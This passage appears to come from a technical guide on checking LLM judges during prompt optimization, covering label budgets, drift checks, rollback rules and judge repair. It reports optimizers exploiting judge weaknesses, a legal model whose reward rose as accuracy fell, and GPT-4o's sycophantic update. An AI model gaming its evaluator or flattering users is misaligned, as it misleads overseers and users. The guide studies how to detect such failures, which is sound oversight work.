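V_e is the variance of the corrected scores across answers, which matters because the n answers are only a sample. V_c measures the uncertainty in the correction, and its contribution falls to V_c/m when m labels are collected. The total cost is an + bm.

An extra dollar spent on judge scores lowers the variance by V_e/(an²), and an extra dollar spent on labels lowers it by V_c/(bm²). If one reduction is larger, the team should move money towards it. At the best split they are equal, which gives

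m/n = √(a/b) × √(V_c/V_e)

When a label costs 16 times as much as a judge score and the two per-item variances are equal, the best m/n is √(1/16), or one label for every four judge scores. Labels then take 80% of the money, and the correction accounts for 80% of the estimate's variance. These two shares always match at the best split. If the correction's share of the variance is larger than the labels' share of the spending, the team should buy more labels.

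Landesberg and Narayan's own experiment failed that test. With 1,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them, about 90% of the variance came from the correction, although labels took only 44% of the money. Those figures imply that V_c/V_e is 0.45, so the rule is to label about 17% of prompts. For the same money, they could have bought 82 labels and 489 judge scores instead of 50 and 1,000, which would have lowered the variance by about 25%. The interval would have been only 13% narrower, so a team doesn't need to get the split exactly right.

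They also report a 14-fold saving. Labelling all five policies' answers to 5,000 prompts would have cost $55.00, while judging all the answers and labelling 5% of one policy's cost $4.05. The two findings are compatible because the saving is relative to labelling everything, and the cheaper method only had to rank the five policies. It ordered 99% of pairs correctly, but one policy was deliberately unhelpful and so easy to place last. For a single policy, the saving was 8.8-fold.

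The $4.05 also excludes the labels needed to test whether the correction still works on each new policy. At the 50 to 200 labels per policy mentioned earlier, testing four new policies adds $0.44 to $1.76, which reduces the saving to between 12-fold and 9-fold. These tests are a large part of why an optimization run needs human checks, so a budget that leaves them out is misleading.

Human ratings cost far more than the GPT-5 labels in that experiment. A human rating at $2 costs 200 times as much as a judge score at $0.01, so with equal variance terms the rule gives one rating for every 14 judge scores. The earlier example of correcting the judge's average used 100 human ratings ($200) and 2,000 judge scores ($20), or one rating for every 20 scores. The rule gives one for every 17 with that example's variance terms of about 0.114 and 0.16, so the split was close to the best one.

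This rule doesn't apply to the $800 the support team spends on judging during the search. The team uses those scores to choose between prompts, and the number of scores it needs depends on how many prompts it wants to try.

### When the judge stops saving money

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a similar square-root rule and identify when to abandon the judge. Their estimate takes the judge's scores at face value and corrects their average with randomly chosen human ratings. For pass-or-fail verdicts, D is the share of replies on which the judge and people disagree, and v = p(1 − p) is the variance of the human verdicts when people pass a share p. The best share of replies to send to people is

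√[(a/b) × D/(v − D)]

If D is about as large as v or larger, the formula no longer applies and all the money should go to human ratings. For example, if a human rating is 200 times as expensive as a judge score and the judge disagrees with people on 15% of replies, people should rate 11% of the replies when the human pass rate is 70%. Once that rate exceeds about 82%, the judge no longer helps. A successful run raises the pass rate, so it can make the judge useless for this purpose even if the judge disagrees with people no more often than before. Giving the judge less weight in the estimate, as PPI++ does, keeps it from making the estimate worse, but the remaining benefit may be small.

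Choosing carefully which replies people rate can also save money. On votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the method of Chae and colleagues needed 37 to 48% fewer labels than random selection to produce an interval of the same width. Their labeling budgets covered 30 to 50% of the data. A typical check covers a much smaller share, so the saving may not carry over.

### Why an ageing correction needs more ratings

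The square-root rule assumes that the labels describe the answers the judge is now scoring. If they come from an earlier prompt, the score gap may have changed since, and the expected squared error becomes

V_e/n + V_c/m + (change in the gap)²

Collecting more old labels does not change the last term. In the earlier example of the confident ending, even a thousand ratings of the original prompt's replies would leave prompt B's corrected score about 8 points too high.

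When the rule is extended to k candidates that answer the same prompts and share one correction, the best number of labels is √k times the number for one candidate, but it is k times that number if each candidate needs its own correction. A run whose correction is useless by the next check needs a new one for each candidate, so it needs √k times as many labels as it would if the candidates shared one. For five candidates with 1,000 prompts each, where the best ratio for a single candidate is one label per four scores, that is 1,250 labels instead of 559.

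Few corrections become completely useless between two checks, so most runs need a number between these. The team can keep an old correction if the mean-residual test supports it, but that test needs fresh ratings too.

### Three ways to spend $2,000

Suppose the support team has $2,000 for all the checks after the first and wants two ratings for every reply. It can afford to have 500 replies rated in total. The table shows the smallest fall in agreement that each check would detect 80% of the time, assuming the starting agreement is known precisely to be 85%.

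| Plan | Detectable fall, each test at 5% | Detectable fall, 5% shared across all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two checks of 250 | 6 points | 7 points |
| Five checks of 100 | 9.5 points | 12 points |
| Ten checks of 50 | 14 points | 19 points |

If the 85% comes from a first check of 400 replies, the falls in the middle column grow to about 8, 11 and 15 points.

These figures count each reply once. Using both ratings improves the middle column slightly, to about 5, 8 and 12 points, but the team would do better to rate more replies. If only a quarter of the replies get a second rating, $2,000 pays for five checks of 160 replies each, and each check can detect a fall of about 7 points.

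The best plan depends on whether the judge's agreement with human ratings falls slowly or suddenly. In the next table, agreement falls either from 85% to 75% in equal steps over 40 rounds, or from 85% to 65% all at once at a random point in the run. The checks are evenly spaced, and each plan has a false-alarm rate of 5 to 6% over the whole run.

| Plan | Slow decline detected by round 20 | Slow decline detected by round 40 | Sudden fall caught at the next check | Average rounds from sudden fall to alarm |
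|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks of 250 | 59% | 99% | Over 99% | 10 |
| Five checks of 100 | 17% | 88% | 99% | 4 |
| Ten checks of 50 | 14% | 65% | 81% | 3 |

Two large checks are best for a slow decline. Ten small checks detect a large sudden fall soonest, but only about one round sooner than five. If the fall is 15 points instead of 20, that advantage disappears, because a check of 50 misses a fall of that size nearly half the time.

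Small checks detect a slow decline more reliably if the team analyses them together. Fitting a straight line to all ten results, with its start fixed at the known 85%, would detect this decline about 97% of the time. But the team would get that result only at the end of the run, too late to save any rounds.

The support team should choose five checks. Ten rated checks would add little, because someone already reads ten replies from each new leader and often catches a gross failure before the next check. With only two checks, a failure soon after round 20 would go unmeasured until the run is over.

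### When a check is not worth its price

A check pays for itself if

chance of a failure × chance of detecting it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Each of the five checks costs $400. If there is a 5% chance that the judge has begun to mislead the search since the last check, and an 80% chance that a check would detect it, the check is worth its cost only if detection would avoid a loss of more than $400/(0.05 × 0.80) = $10,000. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 messages a day and a bad prompt makes an extra 5% of replies fail, at $5 each in follow-up work. The company would lose $2,500 a day, or $10,000 in four days. With an internal tool that answers 50 messages a day, it would take more than two years to lose as much.

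Checks during the run are hard to justify when the run is cheap and nobody uses its output until the end. The support team could save the leading prompt from every round, finish the search, and rate only the final version. If that version is good, the team has paid for one check instead of five. If it is bad, the team can rate the leader from round 20, then the one from round 10 or 30 depending on the result, to narrow down when the judge became unreliable. This works only if the judge failed once and stayed unreliable, and the rounds run after the failure are wasted at $20 each. It would be a poor choice for a training run that costs thousands of dollars a day.

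A check is also wasted if no result would change the team's plans, or if the sample is too small to detect the failure that matters. If ratings of long expert work cost $250 each, even 50 ratings cost $12,500. A team in this position may learn more by having each expert examine a few outputs closely than by estimating an agreement rate with a margin of error of 10 points or more.

### With money for only 50 ratings

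Fifty ratings are too few to spread across scheduled checks, because five checks of ten ratings each would miss almost any drop in the judge's agreement with human raters short of a complete collapse. The team should save the ratings for a blind side-by-side comparison of the final prompt with the original, which needs no earlier baseline.

If people prefer the new reply in 35 of 50 comparisons, the 95% interval for their preference rate runs from 56% to 81%, and the team can be fairly confident that the new prompt is better. If they prefer it in only 28, the team should keep the original prompt or find money for more comparisons. A test of this size detects a true preference rate of 70% about 86% of the time, but a rate of 60% only about a third of the time. Each comparison takes longer than a single rating because the rater must read two replies, so a budget that covers 50 ratings may cover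 fewer than 50 comparisons.

Spreading the comparisons over all 20 prompts in a round would be a mistake. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well a few human comparisons predict people's choices, with or without help from judges. For N candidates and h human comparisons, estimating every candidate's quality from human data alone gives an excess prediction error of about (N − 1)/(2h). If people's preferences follow the judges' shared ranking, and the comparisons are needed only to set its scale, the error is about 1/(2h). Any real difference between people and judges adds Δ. With 20 prompts and 50 comparisons, the error is about 0.19 using human data alone and 0.01 + Δ using the judges' ranking.

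Fifty comparisons are far too few to replace the judge's ranking of the whole batch. They should all go to the top-ranked prompt, because Δ is likely to grow when a search exploits the judge, and that prompt is the most likely to have benefited from this.

The team also shouldn't use any of the 50 ratings to tune the judge or fit a complicated correction. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which had many more labels, simple ways of combining several judges' scores had lower error than a table of every score combination in 16 of 20 comparisons, and clearly lower error in 11 of those. With only 50 ratings, fitting even a simple correction would use up the ratings needed to test the final prompt.

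Some precautions require no human ratings. The team can use a dated snapshot of the judge model, read ten replies from each new top-scoring prompt, and run ten rounds instead of 40. A shorter search may improve the prompt less, but it is also less likely to select a prompt that exploits the judge before the only human test.

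## Deciding whether to continue, stop or roll back

A team that sees a check's results before deciding what counts as failure can nearly always find a reason to continue. Before round 1, the team should write down which statistics it will use, which results lead to which actions, who can override these rules, and what happens to the run while ratings are pending.

### Four kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a minimum level of agreement, such as 80%, but no single number suits every task. In the 13 studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* compares on this measure, judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%.

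A threshold can instead depend on how well human raters agree with each other. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a paper on machine-written literature surveys, the judge's average kappa with human experts was 0.646, and the experts' average kappa with each other was 0.696. The judge would have failed a minimum of 0.70, but so would the experts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behavior, found a similarly small difference, with 86.7% agreement between the judge and people and 88.9% between people.

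There are formal tests for this comparison. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801. This test is easier to pass when the raters differ more from each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the judge with each human rater in turn, gives it a margin because it is cheaper, and accepts it if it wins against at least half of them. That test needs the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by comparing all-human panels with panels in which the judge replaces one person. About 100 items are often enough for it.

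These tests are suited to choosing a judge before the run, when the team can collect many second ratings. A later check has only about 50 replies that were rated twice. If the rule required 95% confidence that the judge was no more than 5 points below the ceiling, a judge exactly at the ceiling would pass only about a quarter of the time.

Agreement and distance from the ceiling don't show whether the judge scores too high or too low. The score gap does, and the threshold should apply to the gap's growth rather than its level. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out that a judge can be too strict by a constant amount and still correlate well with human grades.

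Having people compare the new candidate with an old one measures improvement without relying on the judge, so it can't show whether the judge will guide the next ten rounds well.

| Threshold | Decision it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Level of agreement | Whether to repair the judge | Misses errors that shift in one direction while their total stays the same |
| Distance from the human ceiling | Whether the judge is good enough to start with | Needs many second ratings |
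| Growth of the score gap | Whether to report the judge's gains as progress | Does not show whether quality is rising |
| Human preference | Which version to deploy | Misses faults that raters don't notice |

### A rule for the support run

The support team needs an approved prompt it can always fall back on. This is the original prompt until a later one beats it in a human comparison. At each check, people compare the leading prompt with the approved one on 100 new messages, in addition to the 200 ratings already planned. At $3 per comparison, this adds $300 to each check. A tie counts as half a win for each prompt.

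| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| People prefer the leader in 59 or more of 100 comparisons | The leader becomes the approved prompt |
| Between 41 and 59 | The search continues and the approved prompt stays the same |
| 41 or fewer | People compare the prompts on 100 more messages, and the team rolls back if the leader again wins 41 or fewer |
| Agreement is at least 6 points below the first check | People rate 260 more replies, and the team repairs the judge if the new sample is at least 5 points below |
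| The score gap has grown by at least 6.5 points | People rate 260 more replies, and the team stops reporting the judge's gains if the new sample shows growth of at least 5 points |

With the sample sizes planned earlier, each initial test has a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If a result is uncertain, the search can continue but no prompt can be deployed, because giving customers a bad prompt can do much more harm than running ten more rounds.

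While the team waits for human ratings, it can continue the search from a saved copy of the leading candidate, but it doesn't deploy anything the search finds. If the check fails, the team discards the rounds run after that copy was saved.

One named person outside the team running the search should be able to override the rule. That person can stop the run on suspicion alone. To continue after a confirmed alarm, they must record their reason and order another check before any deployment.

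### Finding the cause of an alarm

The first step, which takes the least effort, is to have the judge re-score the 400 stored replies from the first check. If re-scoring normally changes 6 verdicts but this time changes 34, 29 of them from fail to pass, the judge model or its instructions have almost certainly changed.

If the old version of the judge is still available, the team can also measure how much of the problem comes from the change of judge by having both versions score the current replies. For example, if the score gap has grown by 9 points and the new version's pass rate on these replies is 4 points higher than the old one's, the change of judge accounts for 4 of the 9 points and the other 5 have another cause.

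Next, people re-rate stored replies without seeing the earlier ratings. An ordinary check uses 30 replies, which is enough to detect only a large shift, so after an alarm the team should use about 100. Suppose people passed 70 of the 100 before and pass 80 now, with 13 changing from fail to pass and 3 from pass to fail. A split as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the raters have probably become more lenient. Comparing individual raters can show whether one new person is responsible.

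If the judge's scores and the human ratings of stored replies are both stable, the new replies are probably causing the disagreement. The customers' messages may also have changed, for example because returns increase after Christmas. To check, the team runs the original prompt on the new messages. If the judge overrates the resulting replies as much as the leading prompt's, the change in messages is the more likely cause. If it overrates only the leading prompt's replies, the search has probably found a weakness in the judge, and someone should read the replies that only the judge passed and look for common features.

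### Li's test for a changed judge

Li's *Who Drifted* (June 2026) automates part of this diagnosis for a system already in use. When the average score a judge gives falls, the system may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li runs two monitors based on the betting method described earlier and compares when they raise alarms.

In the main monitor, a cheap judge scores every new output and a stronger judge scores 30% of them. Each combination of topic and scoring criterion has its own account for betting that the stronger judge's average has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level on a 0-to-1 scale. Separating the topics matters because a single account per criterion never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

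In the second monitor, described earlier, the strong judge regularly re-scores stored outputs that have fixed human ratings. A decline in the system cannot affect those scores.

The verdict depends on the order of the alarms:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the stored-output monitor raises one before the main monitor, or no more than W new outputs after it, the verdict is "judge".
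- If the main monitor raises one and the stored-output monitor doesn't do so within that time, the verdict is "system".

The waiting period W is necessary because a stricter judge lowers scores on new outputs too. If the main monitor reacts much faster, the judge's change will lead to a false "system" verdict. A longer wait makes this mistake less likely and doesn't raise the 10% limit on false "judge" verdicts, but it delays a correct "system" verdict.

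Li tested the method on assistant answers from HelpSteer2 and on summaries of Reddit posts, both of which already had human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300. To simulate a worse system, Li drew outputs that the strong judge scored low and the cheap judge scored high. To make the judge stricter, he told the same model to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. The table gives the verdicts for 60 streams per condition, with 200 stored outputs and W = 300.

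| What changed | Answers: none | Answers: system | Answers: judge | Summaries: none | Summaries: system | Summaries: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System | 17 | 41 | 2 | 2 | 56 | 2 |
| Judge | 0 | 3 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With W = 50, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of the 120 answer streams in which the judge had changed, compared with 10 in the table. Storing too few outputs caused far more of these errors. In a separate test, also with W = 50, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 stored outputs and one re-scored after every 20 new ones, the method attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the system on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. With 200 stored outputs and one re-scored after every five new ones, it made this mistake 0 times on answers and 5 times on summaries.

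The method also never attributed the effect of the Gemini model switch described earlier to the system, but this was an easy test because the newer model gave higher scores and the main monitor checks only for lower ones.

When both the judge and the system change, Li's method is meant to return the verdict "judge", because the judge's scores can't show that the system has declined until someone corrects them. A "judge" verdict is therefore no evidence that the system is healthy. The method pools stored outputs across topics, so it can miss a judge that has changed on only one topic. If people's standards change, the stored ratings go out of date. Running both monitors costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

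Stored outputs can't reveal prompts that exploit an unchanged judge. The main monitor would also miss them and give the verdict "none", because scores on new replies would rise.

### Three results and what to do about them

**Agreement falls, but people prefer the new prompt.** By round 20, agreement has fallen from 85% to 77%, and the second sample confirms the drop. Of the 260 replies in that sample, the judge passes 35 that people fail, and people pass 25 that the judge fails. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 4 points higher than people's, close to the 3-point gap at the start. People prefer the leading prompt to the approved one in 61 of 100 comparisons.

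The judge now makes more mistakes, but it still errs in both directions, and the search has found a better prompt. The team should approve the new prompt, continue the run because the search still works, and repair the judge. If the falling statistic were a correlation, the team would first need to check whether the replies had merely become more similar in quality.

**Agreement holds, but the score gap grows.** Agreement is almost unchanged at 84%, but of the 260 replies, the judge now passes 36 that people fail and fails 5 that people pass. This puts its pass rate 12 points above the human rate. The judge's pass rate has risen from 73% to 90%, while the human pass rate has risen from 70% to 78%, so more than half of the reported 17-point gain is overrating.

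The team should stop quoting the judge's pass rate as evidence of progress, just as it would if a correction had failed the residual test proposed by Landesberg and Narayan. The side-by-side comparison can show whether the prompt is still an improvement. If the judge overrates the leading prompt much more than the others, the team should also pause the search, because the judge's errors are probably determining which prompt wins.

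**People prefer an earlier prompt.** At round 40, people prefer the leader to the approved prompt from round 10 in only 38 of 100 comparisons, and in 36 of 100 on new messages. The team should roll back, even if the judge's score is the highest of the run. It should also repair the judge before restarting the search, because the new search could otherwise find the same flaw again.

### Choosing the version to return to

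The approved prompt is the safest choice because it has already won a human comparison. Picking the saved prompt with the highest human pass rate is riskier because luck affects human scores as well as the judge's. With 130 ratings each, the best-scoring of five equally good prompts would appear about 4 points better than it is. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that using the same data to choose a winner and measure its effect also makes the usual confidence interval invalid.

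One remedy is to move each score towards the average of all the scores:

adjusted rate = average + h² × (measured rate − average)

As before, h² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. The team can estimate it by dividing the variance expected from sampling error by the observed variance and subtracting the result from one. In the invented example below, the average is 76.8%, the observed variance is 26.2 and sampling error accounts for 13.7, so h² is 0.48.

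| Saved leader | Human pass rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 71% | 74.0% |
| Round 10 (approved) | 77% | 76.9% |
| Round 20 | 84% | 80.2% |
| Round 30 | 79% | 77.8% |
| Round 40 | 73% | 75.0% |

The adjustment shrinks round 20's lead over the approved prompt from 7 points to about 3. Five scores give only a rough estimate of h², so the adjustment is best used for choosing which prompts to test again. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that selection bias is largest with small samples and near-ties, and that correcting too strongly can increase the total error. When one version is clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate is often better.

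Fresh data is a more reliable remedy. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions of their loops on 64 items that the loops had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Their items had known answers, but the support team has to pay people for ratings, so it should test only the round 20 prompt against the approved one, on 100 new messages. If the round 20 prompt wins on fewer than 59, the team should return to the round 10 prompt, which has had fewer rounds in which to become fitted to the judge's errors. The team should base any estimate of the chosen prompt's quality on the new ratings alone.

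### When testers are uneasy and the metrics look good

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

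Before OpenAI released the update, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was "slightly off", though they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results rather than hold it back on the testers' impressions alone, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

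The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement on the release, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This update might well have passed a threshold based on human preference, because users liked it. Having several favourable metrics helped little because none of them measured the fault. One failed release isn't enough to establish how often testers' unease is justified. But a hold would only have delayed the update, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

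The support team can adopt a similar rule. Any rater can pause approval of a new prompt by pointing to a few worrying replies. The team then has people check perhaps 50 random replies for that fault. Until the results arrive, the currently approved prompt stays in service and the search can continue.

Automatic tests can serve the same purpose for faults the team already knows about. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) optimized the prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They rejected any candidate prompt that did worse on safety or sycophancy tests, then compared the rest by how many users returned the next day.

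### Stopping a good run by mistake

An overly strict rule can also reject changes that together improve the results, as the Ash deployment shows. Over eight rounds of A/B tests, the team kept whichever eligible prompt had the largest measured gain, or the existing prompt if none was better. Seven rounds produced a new prompt, but only two of those gains were convincing on their own. Multiplying the measured gains gave a 29.4% rise in next-day retention. After the team adjusted for the bias from selecting prompts by their measured gains, the estimate was 13.2%, and its 95% interval excluded zero from the fifth round onward. If the team had required a convincing result every time, it would have adopted two prompts instead of seven. However, retention is only a proxy for quality, and a flattering chatbot might also raise it.

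Hu and Tang found a similar drawback in prompt search. In loops with 16 test items, they required a statistically significant gain before accepting any change. On a question-classification task, this rule produced a final gain 7.4 points lower for one model and 12.3 points lower for another than simply accepting the best-scoring proposal did.

The support team's rule avoids much of this loss because it compares each leader with the last approved prompt, so small gains can add up between approvals. A prompt that people prefer 55% of the time has only about a 25% chance of winning 59 or more comparisons. If later rounds raise that preference to 65%, the chance of approval is about 90%.

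An alarm from one check is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the judge has deteriorated at the time of 10% of checks, and a check raises an alarm 80% of the time when the judge has deteriorated and 5% of the time when it hasn't. Out of 1,000 checks, 80 would raise real alarms and 45 would raise false ones, so 36% of alarms would be false. Requiring a second independent sample to confirm the alarm reduces that share to about 3%, provided the starting level is accurate.

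Waiting for confirmation can waste a lot of computation in a long training run. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose training reward rose while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. The fall at step 30 was only five examples and could easily have been chance. By step 45 the fall had reached 14 examples, and stopping there would have avoided nine tenths of the 476 training steps. The fully trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the model before training. These figures come from questions with known answers, so each check took little effort.

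*EvalStop* (2026) models training jobs in which quality on an outside test peaks about 55% of the way through, while the reward model's score keeps rising. In a job like that, the cost comparison made earlier is more likely to favour pausing while people rate the second sample. If the alarm turns out to be false, the pause will only have delayed the run. The team should also keep the versions saved before the alarm, so that it can go back to the best one if the alarm is real.

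## Correcting the judge with new human ratings

After a confirmed alarm, the support team has several hundred new human ratings and a judge that no longer matches them. The team can use the ratings to adjust the judge's scores, change its prompt or retrain it. The table lists these repairs roughly by how much human work they take.

| Repair | Human ratings used | What it can fix | What it leaves in place |
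|---|---|---|---|
| New mapping from judge score to human score | 100 to 200, from an ordinary check | Scores that are too high or too low overall | The order in which the judge ranks replies |
| Corrected examples in the judge's prompt | 20 to 100, with reasons | Mistakes that a few examples can illustrate | Mistakes unlike the examples |
| Rewritten rubric | The disagreements from one or more checks | Missing or ambiguous criteria | Clear criteria that the judge misapplies |
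| Retraining | Thousands | The weight the judge gives to many criteria at once | Errors on kinds of reply missing from the ratings |

### Mapping judge scores to human scores

Suppose people and the judge each score the same 100 replies from 1 to 5. The simplest mapping replaces each judge score with the average human score for the replies that received it. Isotonic regression also requires that a higher judge score never map to a lower human score.

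| Judge's score | Replies | Average human score | Mapped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.6 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.2 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 25 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

People scored the replies in the judge's third group slightly lower than those in its second. Isotonic regression treats the reversal as noise and gives both groups their combined average, (20 × 2.6 + 30 × 2.2)/50 = 2.36. If the merged group were still out of order with a neighbour, the two would merge as well. Across all the groups, the mapping lowers the judge's average from 3.15 to the human average of 2.64, which removes the score gap on these replies.

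*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted such mappings to 330 expert-panel scores, with a separate one for each of three judges and four criteria. The judges had been stricter than the experts, so the mappings raised their scores. Because the maximum stayed at 5, the adjusted scores covered a narrower range. A team that counts a rise of 0.2 points as progress would have to reset that threshold after such a change.

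In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 ways of correcting judge scores on five datasets with five-point human ratings. Their preferred method, quantile matching, replaces a judge score with the human score at the same percentile. It cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points. Across all the methods, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Quantile matching uses only the overall distributions of judge and human scores. It could therefore make even a random judge's scores resemble human ratings in aggregate, and only comparing them reply by reply would reveal the problem.

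A mapping needs few ratings. With 100 ratings, the error on unseen items was about 9% above the lowest that the same run reached, and with 200 it was 5 to 6% above. More ratings did not make the mapping work on the one dataset whose rubric changed from item to item. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate mapping for each rubric or criterion, so the support team would fit one for accuracy and another for tone.

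### Why a mapping cannot remove an exploit

Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did for scores 2 and 3, but like any mapping that preserves the order of scores, it cannot rank a lower-scoring reply above a higher-scoring one. Two replies with the same judge score also get the same mapped score, whatever they contain. If a confident ending raises the judge's score, it can still raise the mapped score, which rewards the search for adding it.

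Mapping the judge's scores to the human scale can change which prompt has the higher average. Suppose half of one prompt's replies score 1 and half score 5, while 90% of another prompt's replies score 3 and 10% score 4. The judge's averages are 3.0 and 3.1, but the mapped averages are 2.6 and about 2.4, so the first prompt moves ahead. This reordering can improve the choice of prompt when the judge's scale is uneven. It cannot happen with a pass-or-fail judge, because the mapped average rises in a straight line with the pass rate.

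In the earlier example, a mapping fitted to the original prompt's ratings ranks prompts A and B in the wrong order. It predicts that people will pass 73% of the replies from A and 75% of those from B, the prompt with the confident ending. People actually pass 75% of A's replies and 70% of B's.

A mapping can change the order of replies if it uses something besides the judge's score, such as answer length, as Landesberg and Narayan allow. The support team could fit separate values for replies with the confident ending. Among those replies, people pass 64 of the 81 that the judge passes (79%) and 6 of the 19 that it fails (32%). With these values, prompt B's predicted pass rate drops to 70% and prompt A moves ahead.

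This works only if someone notices the ending and people rate enough replies that contain it. The search can then switch to a different reassurance that the mapping doesn't cover. The team could instead have software delete the closing sentence before the judge reads the reply. That needs no ratings, but the judge could no longer penalize a false assurance.

### Corrected examples

The next repair is to add human-rated replies to the judge's prompt, each with its verdict and the reason for it. Examples work best in contrasting pairs. For example, one reply might say that a refund is on its way when the order record confirms it, and the other might say the same when no refund exists. If the team showed only the second, the judge might start failing every reassuring reply.

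*Align judges with humans*, a guide from the software company Databricks, explains how to use a tool that revises a judge's prompt based on human corrections. It calls for at least 10 rated outputs and recommends 50 to 100. At least 30% should be outputs that people rated poorly. Poor replies are scarce in a successful run, so the team may need to add failures from earlier checks. Databricks says the process improves the judge's agreement with people by 30 to 50%, but the page gives no data to support this.

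In their drug-discovery study of August 2026, Granqvist and colleagues drew examples from 20 of their 30 human-scored questions and tested the revised judge on the other ten. The final prompt contained eight examples. Each question had four scores, and each score counted as 1 if it matched the human majority, 0.5 if it was one step away and 0 if it was two steps away. The average agreement with the human majority rose from 0.800 to 0.862.

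That gain is too small to be sure of. Ten questions with four scores each give 40 scores, so the total rose from 32 points to 34.5, equivalent to five scores each moving one step closer to the human majority. Even if exactly five scores changed and all of them improved, all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. A mix of improvements and setbacks would be weaker evidence. The question pool also contained five wordings of each of 20 basic questions, so some test questions were probably rewordings of questions used for the examples.

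The original judge's starting score of 0.800 on the ten test questions is a loss of 8 points. When the team took a majority vote over three runs, the judge also lost 8 points across all 30 questions, differing from people by one step on 16 of the 120 scores. Either all the disagreements fell among the ten test questions, or the judge's verdicts differed between the two measurements. If the verdicts differed, part of the improvement could be ordinary variation between runs.

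### Rewriting the rubric

Wahi reported six rounds of judge repair in September 2026. The judge rated code quality in 54 directories from 1 to 5. Wahi measured the original rubric in the first round. The counts of matching directories are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Directories matched | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
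| 1 | None | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limit on the score for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limit on the score for subscriptions left open | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

The four revisions in rounds 2 to 5 brought no lasting gain, but some may still have fixed the specific errors they targeted. For example, the judge had given a service with a serious memory leak 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. A limit on the score for such leaks affects only the directories that have them, so it could have corrected one or two ratings while others shifted by chance.

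Round 6 required the judge to write its rationale before its score instead of after, with no change to the rubric. Exact agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi argues that a judge has to follow a fixed output order, whereas it can ignore advice in a rubric. This change is easy to try, though it may help less with a model that already reasons at length before answering.

The evidence for correcting the judge this way is thin. The reported gain of 9.3 points is relative to round 5, the worst round. The judge matched the human ratings on three more directories than it did with the original rubric. Each figure comes from a single run, although repeating an unchanged test usually changed a result by no more than one case.

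Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. Wahi tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, then used it to label the other 39. The 51.9% therefore mostly measures agreement with another model.

The same problem affects a second result. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories agreed with the labels on 12 of them (80%), but on only 51.9% of all 54. If those 15 are the ones the engineers scored, as seems likely, the judge matched 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning the prompt fit the tuning cases too closely. That is plausible, but the source of the labels also changed, which could explain the drop too. Human scores for some of the 39 would separate the two explanations.

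Before revising a rubric, the team should check whether its raters agreed with each other on the replies the judge got wrong. If the raters disagreed, clearer wording may help both them and the judge. If they agreed, the rubric may already be clear enough, and examples or retraining are more promising. The new wording should describe what makes a reply good, without listing approved phrases. In Wahi's contract case, the optimizer copied words the judge scored highly, and a list of phrases would make such copying easier.

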